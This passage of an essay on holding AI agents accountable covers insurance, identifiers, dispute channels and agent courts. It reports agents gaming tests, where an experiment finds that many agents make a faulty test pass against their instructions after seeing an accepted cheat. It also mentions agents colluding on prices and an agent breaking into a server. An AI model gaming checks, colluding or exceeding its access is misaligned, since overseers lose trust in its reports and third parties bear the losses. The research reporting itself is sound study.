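Australia knew who was responsible because OpenAI admitted it. The guesthouse may have only an IP address in its server log. That address might lead to a cloud company, which will normally reveal its customer's name only under a court order. The guesthouse can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for that order, but the legal fees could easily exceed the $6,000. The name on the account may also be false. If somebody runs a free model on her own computer, no agent provider has a log to hand over.

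Agent identifiers are meant to shorten this search. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching an identifier to each running copy of an AI system, so that people dealing with it could look up facts such as who developed it and whether it had caused earlier incidents. Several internet companies are working on a related method, Web Bot Auth, in which an agent's operator adds a digital signature to the agent's web requests. A site can then check which company sent the agent, and that company's records may show which customer the agent was working for.

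However, an agent that breaks into a server may not sign its requests. Its provider could add the signature where traffic leaves the provider's network, at a point the agent can't control. This might have put OpenAI's name in the Medicare portal's log in June, but someone at Services Australia would still have had to notice the intrusion, and it seems nobody did.

A permanent identifier would be bad for privacy because websites could combine what Ana's agent looked up at a clinic, a divorce lawyer and a hotel, even if none of them knew her name. Identifiers could instead work more like license plates, which the police can trace to a car's owner but a passerby can't. Ana's agent could also use a different number on each site, and a registry could keep the list that links them and open it only under a court order. But that list would make it possible to trace what millions of people do online.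 Thieves would want it, and governments might be tempted to widen their own access.

Compulsory registration of models would probably do more harm than good. Volunteers who publish a free model can't see who downloads it, and nobody could recall the copies already in circulation. It looks more practical to register the people and companies who operate agents, and to require this only when an agent does something that can seriously hurt others, such as spending large sums or changing records on someone else's system. Payment firms and hosting companies could enforce this by refusing unregistered operators. Registration would still burden small developers, so it should be cheap and quick. Criminals would get around it by using stolen names or their own machines, and some victims would never find out whom to sue.

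### When the person responsible has no money

A $50,000 judgment is nearly worthless against someone who has only $2,000. The threat of it also deters them less than it should, because they can't lose more than they have.

Suppose 10,000 people run powerful agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a stranger a $50,000 loss. Together they cause $5 million of losses a year, or $500 each. Here are three ways to make sure the money exists, with invented costs:

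| | Compulsory insurance | Posted collateral | Industry fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Each operator must buy a policy | Each operator deposits $50,000 | Each operator pays a levy into a common pool |
| Yearly cost per operator | $700, if the insurer adds 40% for costs and profit | $4,000, if borrowing costs 8% and the deposit earns nothing | $550, if running the fund adds 10% |
| Reason to be careful | Risky operators may pay more | Operators lose their own money | Little, unless the levy varies with risk |
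| If nobody can identify the operator | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Can still pay |

Collateral gives operators the strongest incentive to avoid harm. It works better for frequent, small losses, such as those covered by a deposit a booking site might require from an agent provider, than for rare, large ones. For those it is far too expensive, and most small developers don't have $50,000 to lock away. Insurance is cheaper because a thousand operators don't all need the full sum at once, but a legal duty to insure achieves nothing if insurers refuse to sell the policy. A compensation fund can pay even when nobody knows who caused the harm, but careful operators then help pay for the harm careless ones cause.

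Drivers in the United Kingdom have long had to insure themselves against injuring others, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people hurt by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A levy on motor insurers funds the Bureau, so insured drivers ultimately pay. A similar arrangement seems the most sensible one for AI agents. Commercial agent providers would have to carry insurance, and a fund would pay when the operator was uninsured or untraceable. The revised EU Product Liability Directive already allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who have a covered loss but can't recover it because no company is liable or the liable one is insolvent.

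Such a fund would attract false claims, since an applicant could blame any data loss on an unknown agent. The fund could require server logs and exclude small losses, but a business with poor logs might then get nothing after a real attack.

### "Quantifying Trust"

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines insurance with collateral for a single job. Its Agentic Risk Standard deals mainly with jobs in which a customer must hand over money before anyone can check the result. An underwriter, a company that takes on a risk for a fee, estimates the chance of failure, then quotes a premium for the customer and a deposit for the business whose agent will do the job. If the job fails in a way the policy covers, the customer's compensation comes first from the deposit, and the underwriter pays the rest. If either side refuses the terms, the customer can go ahead at her own risk.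 The business's fee stays in escrow throughout.

Three formulas set the prices in their simulation:

estimated risk = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp

deposit = M ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (estimated risk − m)))

premium = estimated risk × (M − deposit) × (1 + λ)

p is the true chance of failure and M is the money at stake. The underwriter misses a share fn of the bad jobs and raises a false alarm on a share fp of the good ones. The deposit is half of M when the estimated risk equals m, and s determines how steeply the deposit rises around that point. The loading, λ, pays for the underwriter's costs and profit.

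For Ana's $840, we again assume that one booking in 100 goes wrong. If the underwriter estimates this risk perfectly, m is 20%, s is 10 and the loading is 20%, then the deposit is $840 ÷ (1 + e^1.9), or $109.29. The underwriter has the remaining $730.71 at risk, so the premium is 0.01 × $730.71 × 1.2, or $8.77.

In the simulation, a customer buys cover if she expects to lose more than the premium. Ana expects to lose $8.40, slightly less than the premium, so she would decline unless she was willing to pay a little extra for certainty. If the underwriter wrongly flags just 5% of good jobs, its estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 5.95% and the premium rises to $48.16, which would price out most careful customers.

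Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter estimated risk perfectly and added no loading, 44.6% of customers chose cover and the average customer's loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. A 10% loading was enough to keep it solvent. With a 100% loading, only 12.6% chose cover and the average loss fell by 24%. The underwriter did worst when it mistook every bad job for a good one. Cover was then free, 82% of customers took it, and the underwriter lost $67,483. The simulation counts those customers as protected, although in practice a bankrupt underwriter couldn't have paid them.

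The loss figures also leave out the premiums that customers paid, so they overstate the benefit. Deposits prevented roughly 15 to 20% of failures because some businesses refused to post them and the jobs never went ahead. Some jobs that would have succeeded must have been lost too. Hua and colleagues assume that a business becomes less willing to post a deposit as the deposit grows, whether or not the business is reliable. They don't present their failure rates as realistic, and they consider pricing risk a harder problem than moving money.

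For an outsider, the greater limitation is that the policy protects only the customer. The guesthouse isn't a party to the job, so it couldn't claim. An underwriter could also sell cover for harm to strangers, but that would be much harder to price, because Ana can't lose more than $840 on the payment, while the damage from an agent that breaks into other people's systems has no fixed limit.

### What insurers cover in 2026

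Most businesses that use agents already have some liability insurance, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from it. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover injuries, damaged property and certain other claims, including some over statements that disparage a competitor's business. The inn's complaint about the bedbug story is that sort of claim. If the hotel's policy includes the exclusion, the hotel would probably have to pay the inn from its own funds.

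The guesthouse might get nothing from such a policy even without an AI exclusion, because the standard wording doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property. Professional liability policies are more likely to cover financial losses, but some insurers are narrowing these too. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies that excludes claims over almost any use of AI.

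Other companies sell insurance for AI risks. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI models that perform worse than promised. Armilla, a Canadian company, offers AI liability policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and links its insurance to an audit against that standard. Businesses that build or deploy AI buy these policies to protect themselves, so an outsider benefits only if the business is liable to her and the policy covers that kind of claim.

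Insurers have good reason to be cautious about covering AI agents, because agents that run on the same model can fail together. If 10,000 insured agents each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $50,000 loss, and they fail independently, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. But if they all run on one model, a bad update could produce 10,000 claims at once, costing $500 million instead of $5 million. An insurer can limit its exposure to any one model, much as it avoids insuring every house on the same floodplain. That is difficult when a few companies supply most of the models, so a government might have to cover the most extreme losses before it could make insurance compulsory.

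Private individuals probably have the least insurance cover. A home insurance policy usually pays if its holder injures someone or damages physical property, but it might not cover a traveler whose own agent deleted the guesthouse's bookings. She would then have to pay the $6,000 herself, and if she couldn't, the guesthouse would bear the loss.

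## Do these channels keep systems of many agents accountable to humans?

Accountability requires that a human learn of the harm, trace it to a responsible person or company, contest it and get a remedy, and that the result change how someone builds or uses agents. If the hotel refunds Ana's $840 but lets its agent keep calling other rooms flexible, Ana has a remedy, but the next guest is no better off. The table applies these five tests to the channels described so far.

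| Channel | Learning of the harm | Tracing it | Contesting it | Remedy | Changed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court or tribunal | Only if the injured person notices | Yes, if she can name a defendant | Yes, though a lawyer may cost more than the claim | Reversal or compensation, if the loser can pay | Possible, through published reasons |
| Card chargeback | Only if the cardholder notices | To the merchant, not the agent provider | Yes, usually within about 120 days | The price and related card charges | Some pressure on merchants with many disputes |
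| Signed mandate | Software can catch a broken condition before payment | To whoever signed | Supplies evidence only | None by itself | Little without a rule on who pays |
| Escrow | Software can notice a missing confirmation | Sometimes only to a blockchain address | Until the release or refund deadline | Mostly the money still held | Sellers have a reason to deliver |
| Marketplace dispute system | Through complaints and patterns in its own data | To its account holders | Yes, cheaply | The price, if the site controls the money | Yes at eBay, which changed its listing form |
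| Blockchain jury | Only if a party notices | Sometimes only to a blockchain address | Yes, but appeals cost money | The money in the contract | Little, since jurors may give no reasons |
| AI arbiter | An agent may flag a problem | To the two principals | Yes, for a fee | The money in escrow | No record yet |
| Insurance or compensation fund | Only if the victim notices | Insurance needs a name, a fund may not | Through a claim | Covered losses | Possible, if premiums reflect risk |

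Most of these channels offer some way to contest a bad purchase. They are weakest at the first step, because nearly all of them start only when somebody complains. The best evidence that disputes can lead to a changed product comes from eBay, where one company ran the market, judged the disputes and controlled the listing form. Agents often interact in places where nobody has all three powers.

### Three tiers of control

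In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort such places into three tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, for the country's industry department.

| Tier | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organization | A hotel chain's booking agent passes requests to its billing agent | The hotel chain |
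| Several organizations under shared rules | Ana's agent meets the hotel's agent on a booking site | Each company for its own agent, and the site for what passes between them |
| Open environment | Ana's agent finds an unknown seller on the web and pays in stablecoins | Each company for its own agent, and beyond that only collective efforts such as voluntary standards |

Disputes like Ana's fit best in the middle tier. Reid and colleagues suggest that the shared rules in this tier name arbitrators, set standards of evidence and allow a cancellation period for high-value deals. The rules should also define important words, since two companies' agents can mean different things by the same term, such as "deadline". "Flexible" would be another word to define. The rules should also establish in advance how to resolve a dispute in which both principals insist that their own agent acted correctly.

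The report warns that these controls can undo a bad deal "only at human speed". If an agent closes one deal a minute and repeats the same mistake each time, a person who notices at the end of a 24-hour cancellation period has 1,440 deals to unwind. By then, some sellers will have shipped goods or turned other buyers away. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that some agent actions may be impossible to roll back.

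It matters less that humans are slow when the purchase is a single hotel room. Ana booked in January for June, so the hotel could have taken the room back weeks later and still resold it. A long cancellation period makes sense for purchases like hers, but rapid trading needs checks that run before each deal. Reid and colleagues describe a company that cuts its buying agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. Checking again before the final commitment would have prevented the dispute, which now has to go through the marketplace.

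In an open environment, no shared contract names an arbitrator, and no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms. The report advises companies to treat every counterparty as untrusted and to limit what they can lose to it. This protects the company that deploys an agent but does little for anyone the agent harms. The report leaves dealings between two consumers' agents to later work.

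### Losses too small to notice

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 66 million agent payments made over 157 days and worth $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. If a tenth of that money were overcharges, buyers would lose $610,000 in total but less than a cent per payment. Nobody would file a claim over so small a loss, and few people would ever notice it.

A regulator can act for all the buyers at once. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) got Apple to refund at least $32.5 million for in-app purchases that children made without their parents' consent, and to change how it asked for consent. The case is a fairly close parallel, because the accounts and cards were genuine and the account holders hadn't wanted the purchases. The case also meets the last test in the table, which individual refunds often fail.

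Regulators have limited staff. In 2021 the US Supreme Court also closed the route the FTC had long used to win refunds directly in court, and the agency's other routes are slower or narrower. A regulator also needs to know whom to charge, which is difficult if the seller is a blockchain address that has since disappeared.

Agents could make detection cheaper. A regulator's own test agents could book 100 rooms described as flexible, cancel them all and count the refunds. Such tests would catch a false description even if no guest had complained. Regulators could also compare what different agents pay for the same goods, as Anthropic did in Project Deal.

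### One wrong, many victims

In the earlier example, a hotel sells 1,000 "flexible" rooms and gives 20 refunds. Suppose the missing right to cancel was worth $30 to each of the 950 guests who never tried to use it. Together they lost $28,500, but none of them would sue for $30. If a group claim costs $100,000 to bring, it is worthwhile only with more than about 3,300 guests, so group claims work better against a hotel chain or booking site than against a single hotel.

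The seller's terms may rule out a group claim. Many US companies require customers to arbitrate individually, and in 2011 the Supreme Court sided with a phone company that relied on such a clause in a dispute over $30.22. The European Union, by contrast, has required member states since June 2023 to let approved consumer organizations seek refunds for many customers together.

Language models also make it harder to show that the guests suffered the same wrong, which a court will ask about, because the hotel's agent may have written "flexible" to one, "easy to change" to another and nothing to a third. The hotel could argue that each conversation needs its own trial. The guests could answer that one setting in the hotel's system produced all these messages, but they would need the hotel's records to show it.

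Pooling complaints would help regulators and consumer groups find such cases. If 25 guests complain to ten different card issuers, each issuer sees two or three disputes about an obscure hotel. A shared database would show 25 disputes about one phrase. It should record the merchant, the offer's wording, and also the agent provider, because the fault might lie in a shopping agent that all 25 guests used. It should leave out the guests' names and private instructions.

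Complaint data is biased because some customers complain more readily than others, and agents may worsen this bias. If one provider's agent filed claims automatically, the sellers its users bought from would look worse than equally honest sellers whose customers had less capable agents. Anyone using the data to rank hotels, for example, would have to compare each hotel's complaints with the number of bookings made through the same agent.

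### Agreements at a third party's expense

A dispute system depends on at least one principal being unhappy. When two sellers' agents keep prices high together, both sellers gain, so neither has a reason to complain, and buyers pay more.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways agents could collude on prices. The agents might discuss prices openly, hide signals in wording or in the timing of bids, or learn separately, without exchanging messages, that price cuts bring retaliation. The report cites research on German gas stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing software. That software didn't use language models, but experiments have produced similar behavior in agents that do.

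Suppose the agents of ten hotels keep rates $40 above the competitive level. Ana can't complain because she doesn't know what the competitive rate would have been. Even if she knew, an issuer or arbiter would find that she got the room she ordered at the price she accepted. Competition authorities can punish an agreement to fix prices, but parallel pricing without an agreement is often legal.

The booking site is best placed to notice when prices rise together, because it sees every price change. The report suggests that marketplaces watch for this pattern and suspend the agents involved. But a site that charges 15% commission earns an extra $6 on each overpriced room, so it has a reason to ignore the increases. An independent authority should therefore have access to the same price data. It would also need to investigate before punishing anyone, because hotels can raise their rates together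 for innocent reasons, such as a concert in town.

### Chains that split responsibility

Suppose Ana's agent hires a travel agent's software, which buys a summary of the cancellation terms from another agent. That agent relied on outdated data. Each company has a log of its own part. Reid and colleagues call it a broken attribution chain when nobody can join those logs. They recommend shared identities and records that each participant signs.

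Ana could claim her whole loss from the company she dealt with, as with a subcontracted job, and that company would then have to recover what it could from the others. That might serve her better than a perfect log. It would also make companies choose their suppliers more carefully, although the last solvent company in a chain could end up paying the others' shares.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that the law treat a coordinated system of agents as one accountable entity, much as it treats a corporation. But a group of agents that came together for ten minutes lacks the assets, directors and address that a corporation has, so the law would still have to say which humans pay. The idea looks more workable for a lasting network whose operators could contribute to a common fund.

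Sometimes no single agent's contribution to a harm is decisive. For example, a small price cut by one energy company might lead a million shopping agents to switch to it on the same afternoon. The company may then run short of supply and raise its prices, and the agents may all leave again. Each agent followed a sensible instruction. Compensation makes little sense here, and the useful response is to slow the switching or change how the agents choose.

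Somebody first has to know about such failures, but public incident databases mostly contain cases that have already reached the press, and companies have reputational reasons to keep quiet about the rest. Aviation offers a model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty. Agent providers could have a similar arrangement for near misses, but it shouldn't extend to cases with victims, who need the company's name to make a claim.

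### What a penalty does to an agent

Penalties affect the people who run agents because those people care about losing money. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers some evidence on whether penalties also affect the agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each of the main problems included a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code that merely fooled the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

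In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. These are the results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater | 68% |
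| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments with different designs, so small differences between them mean little. But rejection clearly gave limited protection. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. One likely reason is that honest solutions kept failing, and the cheat was the only passing example in the record they saw.

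A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came early. With the warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had succeeded, but 82% did when the record showed that it had been accepted.

These experiments are weak evidence about fines. The agent only read a sentence about another agent's penalty and had nothing to lose itself. All the tasks involved programming, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, the results suggest that punishing one agent won't reliably deter others that read about it. A fine on the operator works differently, because the operator can change the model, the instructions or what the agents read.

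Those choices made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An operator that expected to pay for its agents' cheating would have good reason to test for such differences.

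The findings also complicate the case for publishing dispute decisions. A public ruling that a hotel's agent won bookings by calling non-refundable rooms flexible would help guests and regulators, but a sales agent that reads it might learn to do the same. Marketplaces could publish decisions for people and keep them out of the material their agents search while selling. Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from a shared record would stop them from spreading.

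### Reputation scores and fresh identities

A bad rating could punish even a seller that no court can reach. ERC-8004, a proposed standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, gives agents a public identity and lets others post feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the standard's use on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

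| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

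At these prices, 1,000 glowing reviews cost $2.70 on Base and $55 on Ethereum, and 1,000 bad reviews of a competitor cost the same. The standard stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open another account and rate it from there. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the ratings in their present form can't serve as a sign of trust.

Ramji and colleagues, who work at the research arm of the stablecoin company Circle, propose rating sellers by payments instead of reviews. A seller's rating depends on the payments that connect it to sellers the buyer already trusts, so payments among even a thousand strangers count for little. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost attackers 20% of those buyers' total spending, which made it about 23 times as hard as under a standard method. But a payment doesn't show that the purchase was any good, and a new honest seller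 would have trouble getting started.

Even an accurate score may not deter a seller that can abandon it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice. In simplified form, a seller gains from cheating if

one-time gain > lost future income + cost of restarting + forfeited stake

Suppose a seller holds $840 of a customer's money. Its business under its present name is worth $5,000 in future profit. Restarting under a new name costs $50, and the new business would soon be worth $4,600. If the seller keeps the customer's money and restarts, it gains $840 and loses $450, so its reputation doesn't protect the customer. If it also had to forfeit a $500 stake, it would lose $950, and honesty would be more profitable. A seller that couldn't abandon its old name might lose nearly all of the $5,000.

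Gatta and colleagues find that a stake can also affect how much effort honest sellers put into their work. A better reputation brings in larger orders, which makes cheating more tempting. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score doesn't limit how much a buyer puts at risk. A wallet could set that limit, for instance by allowing no more than $50 to any seller without a stake or a verified owner, however good its rating.

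Identifiers that lead back to a person would make it harder to start over under a new identity. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows why they are needed. Reid and colleagues note that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per owner. If all of an owner's agents shared one reputation, an owner who lost it could not get it back by creating more agents.

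### Courts inside the agent economy

Some people want agents to have their own courts, and apparently so do some agents, or whoever prompted them. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a post by an AI agent titled "When Agents Need to Sue Each Other". The post proposes an escrow contract, arbitrators who stake collateral, and spending limits, and calls this a complete legal system. Most of the proposal resembles Kleros, and it includes no evident role for the humans whose money is at stake.

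More developed proposals borrow the separation of powers. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to systems in which the same agents plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan proposes a separate branch that checks results before release and can send disputes to a "Judicial DAO", an organization that runs on blockchain rules. Ruan's foundation has a financial interest in the design because its token would pay for the system.

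*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives humans a clearer role. Agents propose and vote on working rules, software carries them out, and a human panel decides disputes. The panel needs at least five members, and they can't judge cases involving their own agents. Every agent has a registered human owner, who can lose their stake as a sanction. This design does well on tracing and remedies, at least for owners who register truthfully.

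It is less clear that real people could do the panel's job. The planned experiment has up to 1,000 agents but simulates the human judges, so it can't show whether people would understand the evidence or keep up with the cases. The system would also lose money under its default settings, taking in $51,000 a month and paying out $98,700, though Ruan and Zhang say that adjusting the settings would restore the balance.

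Tomašev and colleagues' 2025 proposal uses humans more sparingly. AI overseers would watch the market and flag problems, automated judges could freeze a payment while they gathered evidence, and human experts would take only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. Freezing the payment is sensible because it gives people time to act before the money is gone. The freeze should expire unless someone confirms it, because a false alarm could otherwise ruin a small seller.

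The main objection to all such courts is that they can remove humans from the judging. If AI systems choose which cases people see, an error that looks routine will never reach a person. Ana's $840 case is neither complex nor high-stakes, so she might get no human hearing. When agents also write the rules, a human judge may only be able to confirm that the hotel followed a rule, even one no guest would have accepted. An outsider, such as the inn in the false bedbug story, may have no right to appear.

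Sending every case to a person would create the opposite problem. *The Agentic Economy* warns against a human who is "only a symbolic approver without time, competence or authority".

The payments that Ramji and colleagues studied came to about 420,000 a day. If people spent a minute checking each one, the work would take 7,000 hours a day. At $30 an hour, that would cost $210,000 to check payments worth $39,000 in total, so nobody would pay for it.

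*The Agentic Economy* (2026) calls for human oversight, traceable decisions and ways to appeal. Traceability and appeals let a few people concentrate on the cases that matter. Reviewing 100 payments a day for ten minutes each, some chosen at random and some because a person complained, would take about 17 hours and cost $500, or 1.3% of the money involved. The reviewers would also need the power to suspend an operator whose agent kept making the same mistake.
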